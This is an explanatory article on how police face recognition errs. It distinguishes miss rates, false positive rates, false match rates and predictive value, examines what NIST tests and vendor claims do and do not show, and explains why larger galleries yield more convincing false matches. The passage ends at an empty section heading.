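# Why anecdotal reliability claims mislead about the accuracy of AI in use: the case of police face recognition

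## How a face search works and what its error rates mean

Facial recognition software compares faces in photographs and gives a numerical score for how similar they are. Police use it to identify people. A detective may submit a picture of an unknown suspect, often a frame from a security camera or a photo from social media, and the software searches a database of known people for similar faces. Some forces also point cameras at a street or a station and compare everyone who passes with a list of wanted people.

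The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, has tested face recognition software since 2000, so there is a long public record of how often it errs. But people who use AI systems of many kinds mostly judge their reliability from experience, and what they remember can differ widely from the measured error. Police face recognition is the best documented case because there are public tests, known wrongful arrests, and experiments on the people who check the software's output.

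We can compare beliefs about a system's accuracy with its error rate only if we know which kind of error is meant, and published claims often don't specify this. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* describes the London force's street cameras as "highly accurate" and reports 12 false alerts in a year when more than three million faces passed them. An algorithm from the company NEC had an error rate of 0.07% in a NIST test on mugshots of 12 million people, according to Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark*.

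Both numbers are tiny, but they measure different errors. The London figure is the number of alarms for the wrong person as a share of everyone who walked by. It leaves out wanted people the cameras missed, so a camera that never raised an alert would get a perfect score. The Metropolitan Police's log of its operations, *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), has columns for true alerts, false alerts, arrests and faces seen, but none for missed people. NEC's 0.07% is a miss rate, the share of searches for someone in the database that failed to return that person. It leaves out false alarms, so a camera that raised an alert for every passer-by would have a miss rate of zero.

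### From a photo to a list of scores

A face search compares a picture of an unknown person, called the probe, with a database of known people, called the gallery. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), by the scientist who runs NIST's tests, describes the steps. The software finds the face in the probe and aligns it. A neural network then turns the face into a template, a string of numbers that represents its features. The software compares this template with those already stored for the gallery photos and gives each pair a similarity score.

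That score has meaning only in comparison with the scores that the same algorithm gives to pairs of strangers. It is not the probability that two photos show the same person, and its scale differs from product to product. Grother gives the scores of four algorithms for two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2024 algorithm from Idemia produced 6803.72 and a 2025 algorithm from Paravision produced 0.4118, and both results were strong matches. A 2014 algorithm from NEC produced 0.562, which was a failed match even though it is higher than Paravision's score. Fewer than one pair of strangers in two million would score as high as the two Lennon photos on the Paravision algorithm, compared with about one pair in 500 on the NEC algorithm.

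A low score is also ambiguous. It can come from photos of two different people, or from two photos of the same person if one of them is poor. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) notes that, for this reason, developers do not build these algorithms to rule anyone out.

Everything so far also applies to a phone that unlocks when its owner looks at it. The user is in effect claiming to be the owner, so the phone makes only one comparison, between the user's face and the face on file. Engineers call this one-to-one verification. In a police search nobody has claimed an identity, so the software must run a one-to-many search, comparing the probe with the whole gallery, which may hold millions of people. The errors of a one-to-many search are harder to describe, because every stranger in the gallery is another chance of a false match and because the right person may not be in the gallery.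 A search is mated if the person in the probe is in the gallery and non-mated if not.

### With and without a threshold

After the software scores the faces, the system's owner can limit which ones a human sees by setting a threshold, the score above which the system reports a match. Grother gives the example of a search whose eight best candidates score 3.142, 2.998, 1.626 and so on down to 0.016. At a threshold of 3.0, the search returns only the top face. If that face had scored below 3.0, the search would have returned nothing. The threshold is a policy choice, and raising it produces fewer false alarms but more misses.

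Street cameras need a threshold because officers could not look at a list of candidates for each of the thousands of people who pass. On Ilford High Street on 6 January 2026, the Metropolitan Police compared an estimated 18,285 faces with a list of 16,843 people at a threshold of 0.64 and received 12 alerts.

Detectives with a photo from a crime scene have one probe and time to look at many faces, so they usually want an investigative search, which returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, whatever their scores. In such a search, all eight of Grother's candidates would go to a reviewer, including the one that scored 0.016. The list can be far longer. A manager at DataWorks Plus, which supplied the software that Detroit's police used, told Vice (2020) that a search returns hundreds of faces.

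An investigative search always returns candidates, so the software cannot report that it found nobody. If the person in the probe is not in the gallery, the software returns the strangers who look most like him, and the one with the highest score is a lookalike. NIST states that the false positive rate is then 100%. This follows from how the search is set up and would be true of even the best algorithm.

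Some products fall between the two modes. Grother sketches a search with Clearview AI, another supplier to police, in which a threshold of 45 returns no leads. The user may then lower the threshold to 42, which returns two, with scores of 43.1 and 42.8. A user who keeps lowering the threshold until a face appears is in effect running an investigative search.

In the last step, a human reviewer compares the probe with a candidate and concludes that they are the same person, that they are different people, or that the photos are too poor to tell. Street camera systems call for this review only after an alert, but every investigative search requires it, and no other step keeps a lookalike out of the case file. Grother therefore treats the algorithm and the human as one system, with a false alarm rate that depends on both. NIST's tests of search algorithms cover only the software.

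### One hundred searches

To see how the error rates differ, suppose a police force runs 100 searches against a gallery of 1,000 people, with one photo of each. For each search, the system reports the person with the highest score if that score meets a threshold, and otherwise reports no one.

| | Right person reported | Wrong person reported | Nobody reported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mated searches (person is in the gallery) | 34 | 2 | 4 | 40 |
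| Non-mated searches (person is not in the gallery) | 0 | 3 | 57 | 60 |
| All searches | 34 | 5 | 61 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of searches in which the person sought is in the database, here 40 in 100. For a street camera, it is the share of passers-by who are on the watchlist, which is usually far smaller.

The false negative identification rate (FNIR) is the share of mated searches that fail to return the right person. Six of the 40 failed, so the rate is 15%. The FNIR does not distinguish the four failed searches that returned nobody from the two that returned somebody else, although the difference matters considerably to anyone wrongly identified.

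The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of non-mated searches that return at least one person above the threshold. Here it is three of 60, or 5%. It does not count the two wrong people in the mated row.

The false match rate (FMR) is measured per comparison, not per search. A hundred searches of 1,000 photos make 100,000 comparisons, of which 40 pair a person with his own photo and 99,960 pair two different people. If the five wrong people in the table were the only strangers to score above the threshold, the FMR is five in 99,960, or about one in 20,000. The same system's FPIR is one in 20. Apple's figure for Face ID, about one in a million, is a false match rate, which suits a phone that makes one comparison at a time but would be badly misleading for a search through a large gallery.

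To judge whether a match is the right person, a detective needs the positive predictive value, which is the share of reported matches that are correct. None of these rates measures that. Here the system reported 39 people and 34 were right, so the value is 87%. It depends on the base rate as well as the software, so a very low rate of false alarms does not guarantee a high value. The Metropolitan Police put its false alert rate at 0.0003% of more than three million faces scanned, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. The British Transport Police had almost the same rate in a trial at London stations, with one false alert in over 330,000 faces. *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, reports that this was the trial's only alert, so none of its alerts were correct. One alert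 is far too little evidence to condemn a system, but it does show that an officer cannot use a false alert rate per face to judge how far to believe an alert.

The accuracy of the invented system can be stated in at least five ways. It found 85% of the people who were in the database, and its reports were right 87% of the time. It gave the correct answer, a name or an empty result, in 91% of all searches, and it correctly returned an empty result in 95% of the non-mated ones. Among comparisons between strangers, it was right more than 99.99% of the time. A salesman could truthfully quote any of these figures as the system's accuracy. Leonard (2018) reports in *Facial recognition* that, according to Grother, accuracy cannot be a single percentage, and the standard practice is to plot false matches and misses against each other.

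Removing the threshold changes the same software's error rates. Suppose it returns the top-scoring face in every search, and that in the four mated searches that had returned no one, the right person had scored highest but below the threshold. (NIST found thousands of such cases in its 2018 tests.) The system now returns the right person in 38 of 40 mated searches, so the FNIR falls from 15% to 5%. All 60 non-mated searches return a stranger, so the FPIR rises from 5% to 100%. Of the 100 faces returned, 38 are right. Someone could truthfully say either that this system finds 95% of the people in the database or that it is wrong 62% of the time.

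### Claims, measurements and trust

In June 2020 Detroit's police chief, James Craig, told a public meeting that if his officers used the software alone, "96 percent of the time it would misidentify." As the example above shows, this can be true even when miss rates are below 1%. Craig was talking about how often a search by itself would name the right suspect, with whatever photos his detectives had and whether or not the suspect was in the gallery. NIST's miss rates cover only searches for people who are in the gallery.

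The more serious problem is that the 96% was Craig's estimate ("I would say"), and DataWorks Plus told Vice that it kept no statistics on accuracy in real use. The department did count its searches, 70 in 2020 up to 22 June, but that count gives only the grand total in the table and none of the cells. One of Craig's captains added that detectives had mostly reported the matches as not useful. Those reports don't show how many matches were wrong, because detectives can find a correct match useless to a case or, for a while, a wrong one very useful.

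As far as the public record shows, Craig's figure is an anecdotal reliability claim, meaning a statement about a system's accuracy that rests on remembered cases rather than a count of all uses and errors. Such a claim may well be true, and it can be unfavorable to the technology, as Craig's is. Stating it as a percentage does not make it a measurement. The London force's claim of "highly accurate" is a mixed case, because a count supports it for false alerts but no count supports it for misses.

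Perceived reliability is how accurate a user believes a system to be, whatever the belief is based on. Measured error is one of the rates defined above, calculated from searches whose correct answers are known. NIST knows the correct answers because it builds its test searches from photos of people whose identities are on record. A police force seldom knows which row of the table a search belongs to, and its records may not help. In November 2026, New York's Department of Investigation found gaps in the records kept on the city police's use of face recognition, as described in The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*.

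Perceived reliability matters because people act on it. The usual account of how they should act is a 2004 review of trust in automation by the engineering psychologists John Lee and Katrina See. They treat trust as an attitude and reliance as the behaviour that may follow from it, and call trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do. People who trust a system too much will rely on it when it is wrong, and those who trust it too little will ignore it when it is right. Here, trust calibration means how closely people's reliance on a system follows its actual accuracy.

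Trust can be well calibrated even when a system is inaccurate. A detective who knows that most faces on an investigative list are not the person sought, and who discards nearly all of them, relies on the software about as much as its accuracy warrants. Another of Lee and See's criteria is whether trust rises and falls with a system's ability from one situation to the next. An officer who trusts the top face on an investigative list as much as an alert from a camera with a high threshold fails that test, even if the same algorithm produced both.

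## What the NIST tests measure and which conditions they assume

NIST's one-to-many test was part of the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) until 2023, when the agency split that program in two, according to Biometric Update's *NIST splits FRVT into face biometrics and facial analysis evaluations*. The accuracy tests now run as the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE). Many of the figures vendors publish, including NEC's 0.07%, come from the one-to-many test. How far such a figure applies to a police search depends on which photos NIST used and what it counted as an error.

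### How the test works

Developers send NIST their software in compiled form, so the agency can run it but cannot see how it works. NIST accepts a new submission from each developer every four months. It keeps the test photos secret so that nobody can train or tune an algorithm on them. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2021), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, consider this important because suppliers very often have no access to their customers' photos either. The submissions are prototypes from research laboratories, so they may differ from the products on sale.

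The 2021 edition used six kinds of photo. In the best known part, NIST searched a gallery of 12 million people, with one police mugshot of each, using other mugshots. It also used side views and desktop webcam pictures to search mugshots. For border control, it used photos from immigration lanes and from kiosks for registered travelers to search a gallery of portraits like those in visa applications. The kiosks resemble cash machines, and their pictures were not originally meant for automated face recognition. In many of them, the face looks down or runs off the edge of the frame.

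Detectives often start from a security camera frame or a social media photo, and neither is among the six kinds of image. The 2019 edition of the NIST test did include photos from the internet. NIST has a separate test for video of people who are not posing, and lists footage of a convenience store crime among the possible uses.

NIST also removes unsuitable images from its tests. In March 2020 it took out some photos, mostly side views, tattoos of faces, faces on T-shirts and photographs on the wall behind the person. Miss rates fell for every algorithm. The correction was reasonable, but detectives working with a frame from a crowded shop have to screen out such faces themselves.

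NIST calculates two scores from each set of searches. The first, for investigative search, uses no threshold, and the usual headline figure is the share of mated searches in which the right person does not come first. Without a threshold, the FPIR, the share of non-mated searches that return anyone, is 100% by design. For the second score, NIST sets a threshold high enough to keep the FPIR low, and a right person who scores below it counts as a miss. The FPIR was 0.3% in the 2023 leaderboard, according to Neurotechnology's vendor page *FRVT 1:N Identification*.

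An FPIR limit of 0.25% is strict. Grother and colleagues ran 331,201 non-mated searches against the 12 million mugshots, which makes almost four trillion comparisons between different people. At that limit, 828 of the searches return a false match, which is an FMR of about one in five billion comparisons.

### Results since 2010

In NIST's 2010 test, the best algorithm failed to rank the right person first in about 8% of mated searches among 1.6 million people. NIST reported an improvement of up to 30% by 2013. The large gains came after that, when developers adopted deep neural networks. The 2018 test used 26.6 million photos of 12.3 million people (NIST, 2018), and 0.2% of searches failed, as Machine Design reported. By then, at least 30 developers had surpassed the best algorithm of 2013. In 2021 the best miss rate was close to 0.1%, about 80 times lower than in 2010, even though the gallery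 had grown to 12 million.

The 2010 and 2021 figures are for investigative searches, in which every non-mated search returns someone (an FPIR of 100%). When Grother and colleagues set a threshold that let only one non-mated search in 1,000 return anyone, the two best algorithms missed between 3% and 5% of the people in the gallery, and the other leading algorithms missed more than 8%. Even the best algorithms missed at least 30 times as many people as in the investigative searches, although the photos and the gallery were of the same kind.

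Some strangers get very high similarity scores, and a threshold high enough to exclude them also excludes correct matches whose photos are old or poor. These strangers include twins and lookalikes. A few apparent strangers are actually the same person on file under a second identity, so the software's match is correct despite the error in the records.

The camera matters just as much. With kiosk photos, error rates in 2021 were often above 20%, even for the more accurate algorithms. Software of the same generation could therefore miss one person in 1,000 or one in five, depending on the camera.

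News reports seldom give the FPIR. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* reported in 2023 that Idemia "correctly matched 99.88 percent of 12 million faces." Twelve million is the size of the gallery, not the number of faces NIST searched for, and 99.88% corresponds to a miss rate of 0.12%. NEC reached the same figure about a year later, according to Biometric Update's *NEC facial recognition takes top score*. Neither percentage measures false positives.

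By 2025 the leading algorithms had little room to improve on mugshots. In *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition*, a talk on behalf of the American vendor ROC, Klare (2025) used NIST's one-to-one results to compare the ten best algorithms of the past three years with the ten best older ones, and found much the same error rates on mugshots. Klare did not know what the remaining errors were, but suggested twins, poor photos, lookalikes or mistakes in NIST's labels. He asked whether humans might be wrong when all the best algorithms reject the same label.

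Algorithms were still improving on harder photos. Over the same three years, errors on border photos fell by a factor of about 1.5, and errors on faces turned by more than 45 degrees fell by a factor of more than three. Given a side view, several algorithms ranked the right person first among 1.6 million people about 95% of the time, which is better than the 2010 winner did in a gallery of that size. Mugshot searches with a threshold (at an FPIR of 0.3%) were also still improving. A ranking on the easiest photos therefore now separates the products very little, and it cannot show which would do best with a frame from a gas station camera. Klare wants NIST to add its test of unposed faces in video to the regular program.

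NIST closed its tests until September 2025 to install new computers and datasets (Biometric Update, *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade*, 2025), so figures from before and after the break may not be strictly comparable. The leaders are closer together in the 2026 results. *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* (Singal, 2026) describes vendors competing on side views and on how well their software scales. By September, a little-known American newcomer, TrueSight Laboratories, was high on the one-to-many leaderboard (Singal, *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy's multidimensionality*, 2026). New developers must now reach a minimum accuracy in one-to-one comparison before they can enter the one-to-many test (Singal, *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*, 2026). This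 will keep weak newcomers off the leaderboard, but it does not affect weak software already in use.

### Grother's conditions

Grother and colleagues wrote in 2021 that an advocate might call the recognition of cooperative people a solved problem, and that one could refute this. In June 2026 Grother returned to the question in a talk titled "Face Recognition: A Solved Problem?" He said that a search "will succeed 100% of the time if" five conditions hold: the algorithm is recent and among the best, the right person is in the database, that person's photo there is not too old, nobody has manipulated the image, and the image has only limited quality problems. He added caveats about twins, covered faces, deliberate attacks, demographic differences and the details of the application.

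Grother calls the range of acceptable images the "capture envelope." It covers pose, lighting, expression, resolution, blur and anything that hides the face. One version on his slides allows the head to tilt sideways by 8 degrees and to turn or nod by 5, but current algorithms can handle much larger angles. He put his own 2004 portrait into a gallery of 12 million other people and searched for it with ten algorithms. The portrait came first, with a high score, even when the search photo showed him turned by 90 degrees. With another search photo, it did not make the top 50, and with yet another, only one algorithm found it, in 15th place. Grother presents this demonstration with one man's face as an illustration of the technology's power, not as an error rate.

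The 100% figure is hard to disprove because the limits of the envelope depend on the algorithm, so someone can always explain a failed search by concluding that the photo was outside the envelope. Grother also leaves the age limit open, giving it only as "X years." The conditions are more useful as a list of things to check in a particular search than as a promise about accuracy.

A police force can fall short of the accuracy in NIST's tests simply by not updating its algorithm. Grother lists legacy algorithms as a risk and recommends contracts that allow regular replacement. Current algorithms easily match the two photos of John Lennon, but a 2014 algorithm from Cogent gave them a score that 48% of pairs of strangers would also reach, so the score was almost worthless as evidence. NEC's algorithm from the same year also failed on the pair, though NEC is now one of the leaders. A force still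 using NEC's 2014 software could truthfully say that its supplier does very well in NIST's tests, but those results come from newer algorithms.

Even among algorithms of the same period, Grother and colleagues found miss rates from a few tenths of one percent to more than 50% in the same scenario. Versions from a single developer could differ by a factor of ten. NEC submitted two versions, one of which prepared templates much faster but missed twenty times as many people. A buyer who needs speed might choose the faster one, and nobody could tell from the supplier's name on the contract which version was in use.

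The same team measured the effect of aging by putting the earliest photos of 3.1 million adults into a gallery and searching it with 10.3 million newer photos, taken up to 18 years later. Misses rose steadily as the gap between photos grew, and aging increased them considerably more than enlarging the gallery to 12 million people did. The choice of software mattered here too, since the more accurate algorithms made fewer errors after 18 years than middling ones did after four. Unlike passport photos, police mugshots aren't renewed on a schedule, so they keep getting older until the person is arrested again.

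Most of Grother's examples of manipulation concern fraud, such as a passport photo that blends two faces so that both people can travel on it. But police officers alter images too. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (Cuellar, To and Mehrotra, 2025) cites the case of an officer who pasted facial features from sharp pictures onto a suspect's poor photo before running the search, so the software compared the gallery with a composite face that belonged to no real person.

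Better software can help with old photos and odd angles, but it cannot find a person who is not in the database. NIST's miss rates leave out searches for such people.

### Poor images and false matches

A poor probe causes misses because it lowers the score of the right person. Grother warns that it can also cause false positives. His extreme example is an image of 32 by 24 pixels, or 768 in total, whereas a good portrait from an SLR camera has about six million. The neural network turns both into templates, and an algorithm gave a high score when it compared the tiny image with a photo of somebody else. He advises keeping such images out of the network altogether.

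This probably happens because the network learned from much more detailed pictures. The tiny image lacks the features that distinguish one person from another, and what remains, such as the outline of a head or the coarse blocks of the picture, may be common to many people. A threshold offers little protection, because whoever set it probably based it on scores from normal photos. Grother's charts also show both kinds of error rising as the head turns to the side.

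Cuellar and colleagues ran an experiment on image quality and got a partly different result. They generated 50,000 faces with StyleGAN3, a program that makes realistic portraits of people who do not exist. They drew a gallery of 167 faces and a set of 167 probes from these, with 83 of the probes having a counterpart in the gallery. They then changed the contrast, brightness, sharpness, pose or resolution of the probes, one at a time and by varying amounts, and ran the searches with ArcFace, a well-regarded open-source algorithm, at its developers' recommended threshold. They repeated the procedure 256 times.

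Misses increased as the images got worse, especially with motion blur and low resolution. False positives were most frequent when the images were close to their original quality, although low contrast and high brightness could also produce many. The highest false positive rate was about one-twentieth of the highest miss rate. Error rates were higher for women and Black people. Cuellar and colleagues think degradation lowers strangers' scores as well as those of the right people, which filters out some false matches. They worry that investigators are least likely to question a match when the photo looks good, which is when this algorithm produced most of its false matches.

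The experiment shows only how one algorithm behaved in a small, artificial setting. Its gallery of 167 is tiny by police standards. The mated probes were edited copies of the gallery pictures, which made the test easier than a real search, where the probe comes from another day and another camera. However, the software had to process images even when it could not detect a face in them. This made the test harder, so Cuellar and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound on performance. They also varied one defect at a time, while a frame from a night-time video may be dark, blurred and taken from above. The generated faces may also be less varied than real ones.

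For these reasons the experiment does not refute Grother's warning about tiny images, though his example does not show that blur usually creates false matches. Algorithms can differ in how they handle images unlike those they were trained on, so a police force would have to test its own software to know whether such images lead it to make false matches or to miss true ones.

The disagreement matters less than it seems in an investigative search, because such a search always puts someone at the top of the list. If blur lowers the right person's score enough to push him out of first place, a stranger takes his place, so a miss at first rank is also a false lead, however low the stranger's score.

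Software that rates image quality is less useful for screening out bad probes than it used to be. Tests by NIST, the US Department of Homeland Security and the UN refugee agency show that poor quality scores do not always predict a failed match, as Singal reported in *Better face recognition exposes limits of image quality scores* (2026). A strict quality filter would therefore discard some photos that a good algorithm could have matched.

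### How vendors cite the tests

Vendors have a strong commercial reason to take part. Many public and private buyers expect a NIST evaluation, and some contracts require one, according to Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms*. Vendors soon announce good results in press releases.

IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French company that supplies some 600 government agencies, announced in August that it had come first in most of NIST's one-to-many scenarios, including the search among 12 million mugshots. It also said it had reduced errors on border photos by more than 40% since its 2025 submission. The company described the test as an evaluation of "real-world scenarios" and named law enforcement investigations among them.

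The release contains no miss rate and no FPIR. A 40% reduction could mean a fall from 10% to 6% or from 0.10% to 0.06%, and that difference would matter to a customer. The law enforcement scenario is a search with mugshots, which are taken with the suspect standing in front of a police camera. A detective trying to identify an unknown man in a video frame has a much harder problem.

Other vendors make larger claims or compare themselves with only some competitors. ROC (2025) wrote that a NIST ranking "confirms ROC's position as the trusted backbone" of high-stakes identity operations worldwide, which is more than an accuracy test can confirm. Innovatrics published a chart of miss rates at first rank for "selected" vendors, although it included NIST's notice that the results are not an endorsement. NIST attaches a similar disclaimer to its reports, and Grother's slides label the benchmarks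 as neither certification nor procurement.

Test results can also be misreported. Biometric Update's *ROC highlights facial recognition algorithm’s consistent performance in NIST tests* gave the company's miss rate on immigration and kiosk photos as just below "0.001 percent," or one search in 100,000. That would be about a hundred times lower than the best miss rates on mugshots, which are easier to match. The figure was probably a proportion of 0.001, which is 0.1%.

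Suppose a police force uses Idemia's software and wants to know what the August result means for its own searches. It would have to compare its probes with NIST's photos and find out which version it runs, since the winning algorithm may be years newer or not yet on sale. NIST sets a threshold for each algorithm to reach a chosen FPIR, while detectives mostly search without one, and a force that does use one may have picked a different value. NIST's tests also leave out the employee who reviews the list, so even a perfect copy of the test conditions would not give the error rate of the force's whole procedure.

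Vendors can reply that no better evidence exists than the NIST tests, and that these strongly favor the technology. NIST does not sell face recognition, tests every developer's algorithms on the same secret photos, and publishes failures under the developer's name. Few other AI products have a public record of this quality. The gains in accuracy are also too large to be an effect of test design, and they extend to harder photos such as side views. A police force that replaced a 2014 algorithm with a leading one from 2026 would almost certainly find more of the people it is looking for, even with the same poor search photos. Critics who quote the 2021 kiosk error rates as current make the opposite mistake and understate the technology's accuracy.

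The tests are good evidence of which product to buy and how fast the field has moved. They do not measure the error rate of a police search, though people sometimes use them as if they did. Cuellar and colleagues, who are otherwise careful about the limits of laboratory results, print a table that gives face recognition a false positive rate of 0.0001%, compared with 0.1% for fingerprint examination and about 1% for firearms comparison. They conclude that face recognition is more accurate than many traditional forensic methods.

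The 0.0001% comes from NIST's one-to-one test. It equals a false match rate (FMR) of one in a million, the level at which Grother's chart of one-to-one results reports misses. So it looks like a setting the testers chose rather than an error rate they measured, and it applies to a single pair of photos. The fingerprint figure comes from a study of human examiners' decisions on marks of the kind left at crime scenes. Face recognition may be more accurate than fingerprint examination, but showing this would require testing it in the same way, with poor probes, a large gallery and a person making the final decision.

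## Why larger databases return more convincing strangers

Every photo in a database is another chance of a false match. Software that almost never produces one when searching a town's database can therefore produce one in nearly every search of a national database, even with the same threshold and no fault in the program.

Investigative searches always return someone, and they also become riskier as the gallery grows. This is because the best-scoring stranger among millions looks more like the person in the probe image than the best-scoring one among hundreds.

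### Adding up the false matches

NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* derives the usual formula, the binomial model. Take a non-mated search of a gallery with one photo each of N people. It returns nobody only if all N comparisons score below the threshold. A single comparison does so with a probability of 1 − FMR, where FMR is the false match rate. If the comparisons are independent, all of them do so with a probability of (1 − FMR)^N. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the probability that at least one does not:

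FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

As long as the FMR is far below 1/N, the result is close to N × FMR, so doubling the gallery doubles the share of searches that return a stranger. The table gives the results for an FMR of one in a million.

| People in the gallery | Average number of strangers above the threshold (N × FMR) | FPIR |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
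| 12 million | 12 | over 99.99% |

The approximation fails in the last two rows. In a gallery of a million people, searches return one stranger on average, but some return two or three and others return none, so only 63% return at least one. With 12 million people, the average is 12 strangers, and only about six searches in a million return none.

The formula also gives the FMR needed to achieve a given FPIR. NIST's leaderboard for searches among 12 million people allows an FPIR of 0.3%, which requires an FMR of about 2.5 in 10 billion, 4,000 times as strict as one in a million. Extra photos of the same people lower the required FMR further. When NIST put 26.1 million photos of 12 million people into a gallery in 2018, an FPIR of 0.25% required an FMR of about one in 10 billion, half of what one photo per person would have allowed.

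Some galleries are so large that nobody could check whether an algorithm achieves the false match rate (FMR) they need. *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues, 2026) cites Clearview AI's figure of more than 70 billion images. An FPIR of 0.3% in a gallery that size would require an FMR of about one in 23 trillion. NIST's 2021 test made almost four trillion comparisons between strangers, too few to expect even one error at that rate. Many of Clearview's images must show the same people, which makes the problem smaller, but the company does not say how many different people they show.

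With street cameras, the number of comparisons also multiplies with the number of passers-by. The Metropolitan Police's operation in Ilford involved about 308 million comparisons. At an FMR of one in a million, officers would have received about 308 false alerts. They received 12 alerts, so even if all were wrong, the rate would have been about one in 26 million. The police had evidently set a much stricter threshold than one giving an FMR of one in a million, as a watchlist of that length requires.

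### Where the model fails

The binomial model assumes that every comparison is equally likely to produce a false match and that the errors are unrelated. Drozdowski, Rathgeb and Busch (2021), in *Demographic Fairness in Face Identification*, tested it with ArcFace on mugshots of about 13,000 people and found that it somewhat overestimated the FPIR, probably because false matches cluster. If ten unusual probes each falsely match ten strangers, only ten searches go wrong, whereas the same FMR would produce 100 wrong searches if each false match fell on a different probe.

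A more important exception is the significant minority of search algorithms that, according to NIST, do not score each pair of photos separately and then sort the results. Some of these adjust the highest stranger scores so that the false positive identification rate (FPIR) stays flat as the gallery grows. In NIST's example, the FPIR of a SenseTime algorithm rises in proportion to the gallery, while that of an NEC algorithm does not. One-to-one results cannot predict the FPIR of an algorithm that makes this adjustment, so a buyer has to run actual searches to measure it.

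Stabilizing the scores helps anyone who uses a threshold, and critics who multiply a vendor's FMR by the size of a database may considerably overstate the number of false alarms. But software that lowers strangers' scores more in a large gallery could also lower the right person's score if his photo is poor. Stabilizing the scores also doesn't help a detective who searches without a threshold, because changing a stranger's score doesn't change how much he looks like the suspect.

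### The best of many strangers

In an investigative search, the FPIR is 100% whatever the size of the gallery, so it doesn't show the effect of adding people. But the same formula gives the chance that the lookalike reaches a particular score. If only one pair of strangers in a million reaches that score, the lookalike reaches it in 0.1% of searches among 1,000 people and in 63% of searches among a million. As a rule of thumb, the lookalike in a gallery of N people has a score that about one stranger in N would reach. Similarly, the tallest person in a city is usually taller than the tallest in a village, even if the average height is the same.

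In *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026) measured how much the likeness between a man and his most similar stranger grows with the size of the gallery. They took probe photos of eight men from a collection of police mugshots and used ArcFace to find the most similar other man in galleries of 500, 5,000 and about 24,000 images. All the photos were of Black men, so only the size of the gallery was meant to vary. The average similarity of the closest stranger was 0.181 in the smallest gallery, 0.249 in the middle one and 0.406 in the largest. The strangers found in the largest gallery were no more similar to other men from the collection than those found in the smallest, so their likeness was specifically to the man in the probe.

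Eight men is a small sample, and only the difference between the smallest and largest galleries was statistically significant. The largest gallery also came from a later version of the collection, which may explain part of the last jump. That jump was more than twice the first, although the gallery grew only fivefold instead of tenfold. The direction of the effect is not in much doubt, however, because adding more scores tends to raise the maximum.

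In an earlier paper from 2024, which Argueta and colleagues summarize, Pangelinan's team found that enrolling more people raised the top scores among strangers, while the right people's scores stayed about the same. The gap between them therefore narrows.

Friedman, Stern and colleagues (2022) found in *Biometric Performance as a Function of Gallery Size* that the distribution of stranger scores does not change as the gallery grows. This is consistent with the result from Pangelinan's team, who looked only at the highest stranger score in each search, while Friedman's team looked at the scores of all pairs of strangers, most of which are low in any gallery. *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification* (2023) also shows this difference, with the highest stranger scores centering on a higher similarity than the scores of ordinary pairs.

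### Finding the right person

Larger galleries contain closer lookalikes, and some of them outrank the right person. Friedman and colleagues simulated people with ten measurable features each and found that the right person came first in about 58% of searches among 1,000 people but in less than 15% among 64,000. Each doubling of the gallery lowered the rate by about seven percentage points. They found the same pattern with real mugshots in galleries of 1,000 to 9,000 people. Adding more features could stop the decline.

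Their error rates for one-to-one comparisons barely changed in the same experiments. A vendor who reports only those rates could publish the same figures whether its product searches 1,000 people or 64,000, even if the product finds the right person four times as often in the smaller gallery.

In an earlier experiment, *Face Identification in Large Galleries*, Vareto, Costa and Schwartz (2016) also found that accuracy fell markedly as they added strangers, up to 10,000 of them. It fell more in a dataset with four photos of each person sought than in one with fifty. Their method predates the neural networks now in use, and they describe the work as preliminary.

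Good modern software loses far less accuracy as the database grows. When the person sought was in the database, the best algorithm in NIST's 2018 tests failed to rank them first in 0.26% of searches among 640,000 people and in 0.31% among 12 million. On a curve NIST fitted to such results, doubling the database multiplies the miss rate by only about 1.04. Friedman and colleagues had deliberately used few features, so their system had little information to tell people apart. Leading algorithms have much more, and with two good mugshots the right person usually scores well above the highest-scoring of 12 million strangers. NIST considers this slow growth in misses the basic reason face recognition is useful in large databases.

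A poor probe removes part of that advantage. Pangelinan and colleagues searched galleries of 2,500 to 12,500 people with original-quality mugshots and with the same photos reduced to 14 by 14 pixels. They gave the software the best possible threshold for each condition, which no police force could know in advance. With the original photos, the software misjudged whether the person was in the gallery in about 0.1% of searches of the smallest gallery and 0.2% of searches of the largest. With the reduced photos, it was wrong in 28% and 35% of searches, respectively. The best threshold rose with gallery size because strangers' scores rose.

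Image quality made far more difference than gallery size in this experiment. Pangelinan and colleagues warn against concluding that size is unimportant, since NIST's gallery holds about a thousand times as many people as theirs. They leave open which factor would matter more in a database of millions.

In the same experiment, the team ran each search with ten versions of one algorithm that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. When the person in a good photo was missing from the gallery, the ten versions together ranked about four different strangers first, on average. All ten agreed on the same stranger in only 6% to 8% of searches. Galleries of this size usually contain several people with similar scores rather than a single lookalike, and chance differences in training determine which of them comes first.

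Pangelinan and colleagues propose using this disagreement as a warning that the person is not in the gallery, which requires no threshold. With the tiny photos, the method wrongly accepted an absent person in only about 2% or 3% of searches, but it also rejected more than half of the people who were present. It could work less well with a larger gallery, which is more likely to contain a stranger so similar that all ten versions select him.

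### Who is in the gallery

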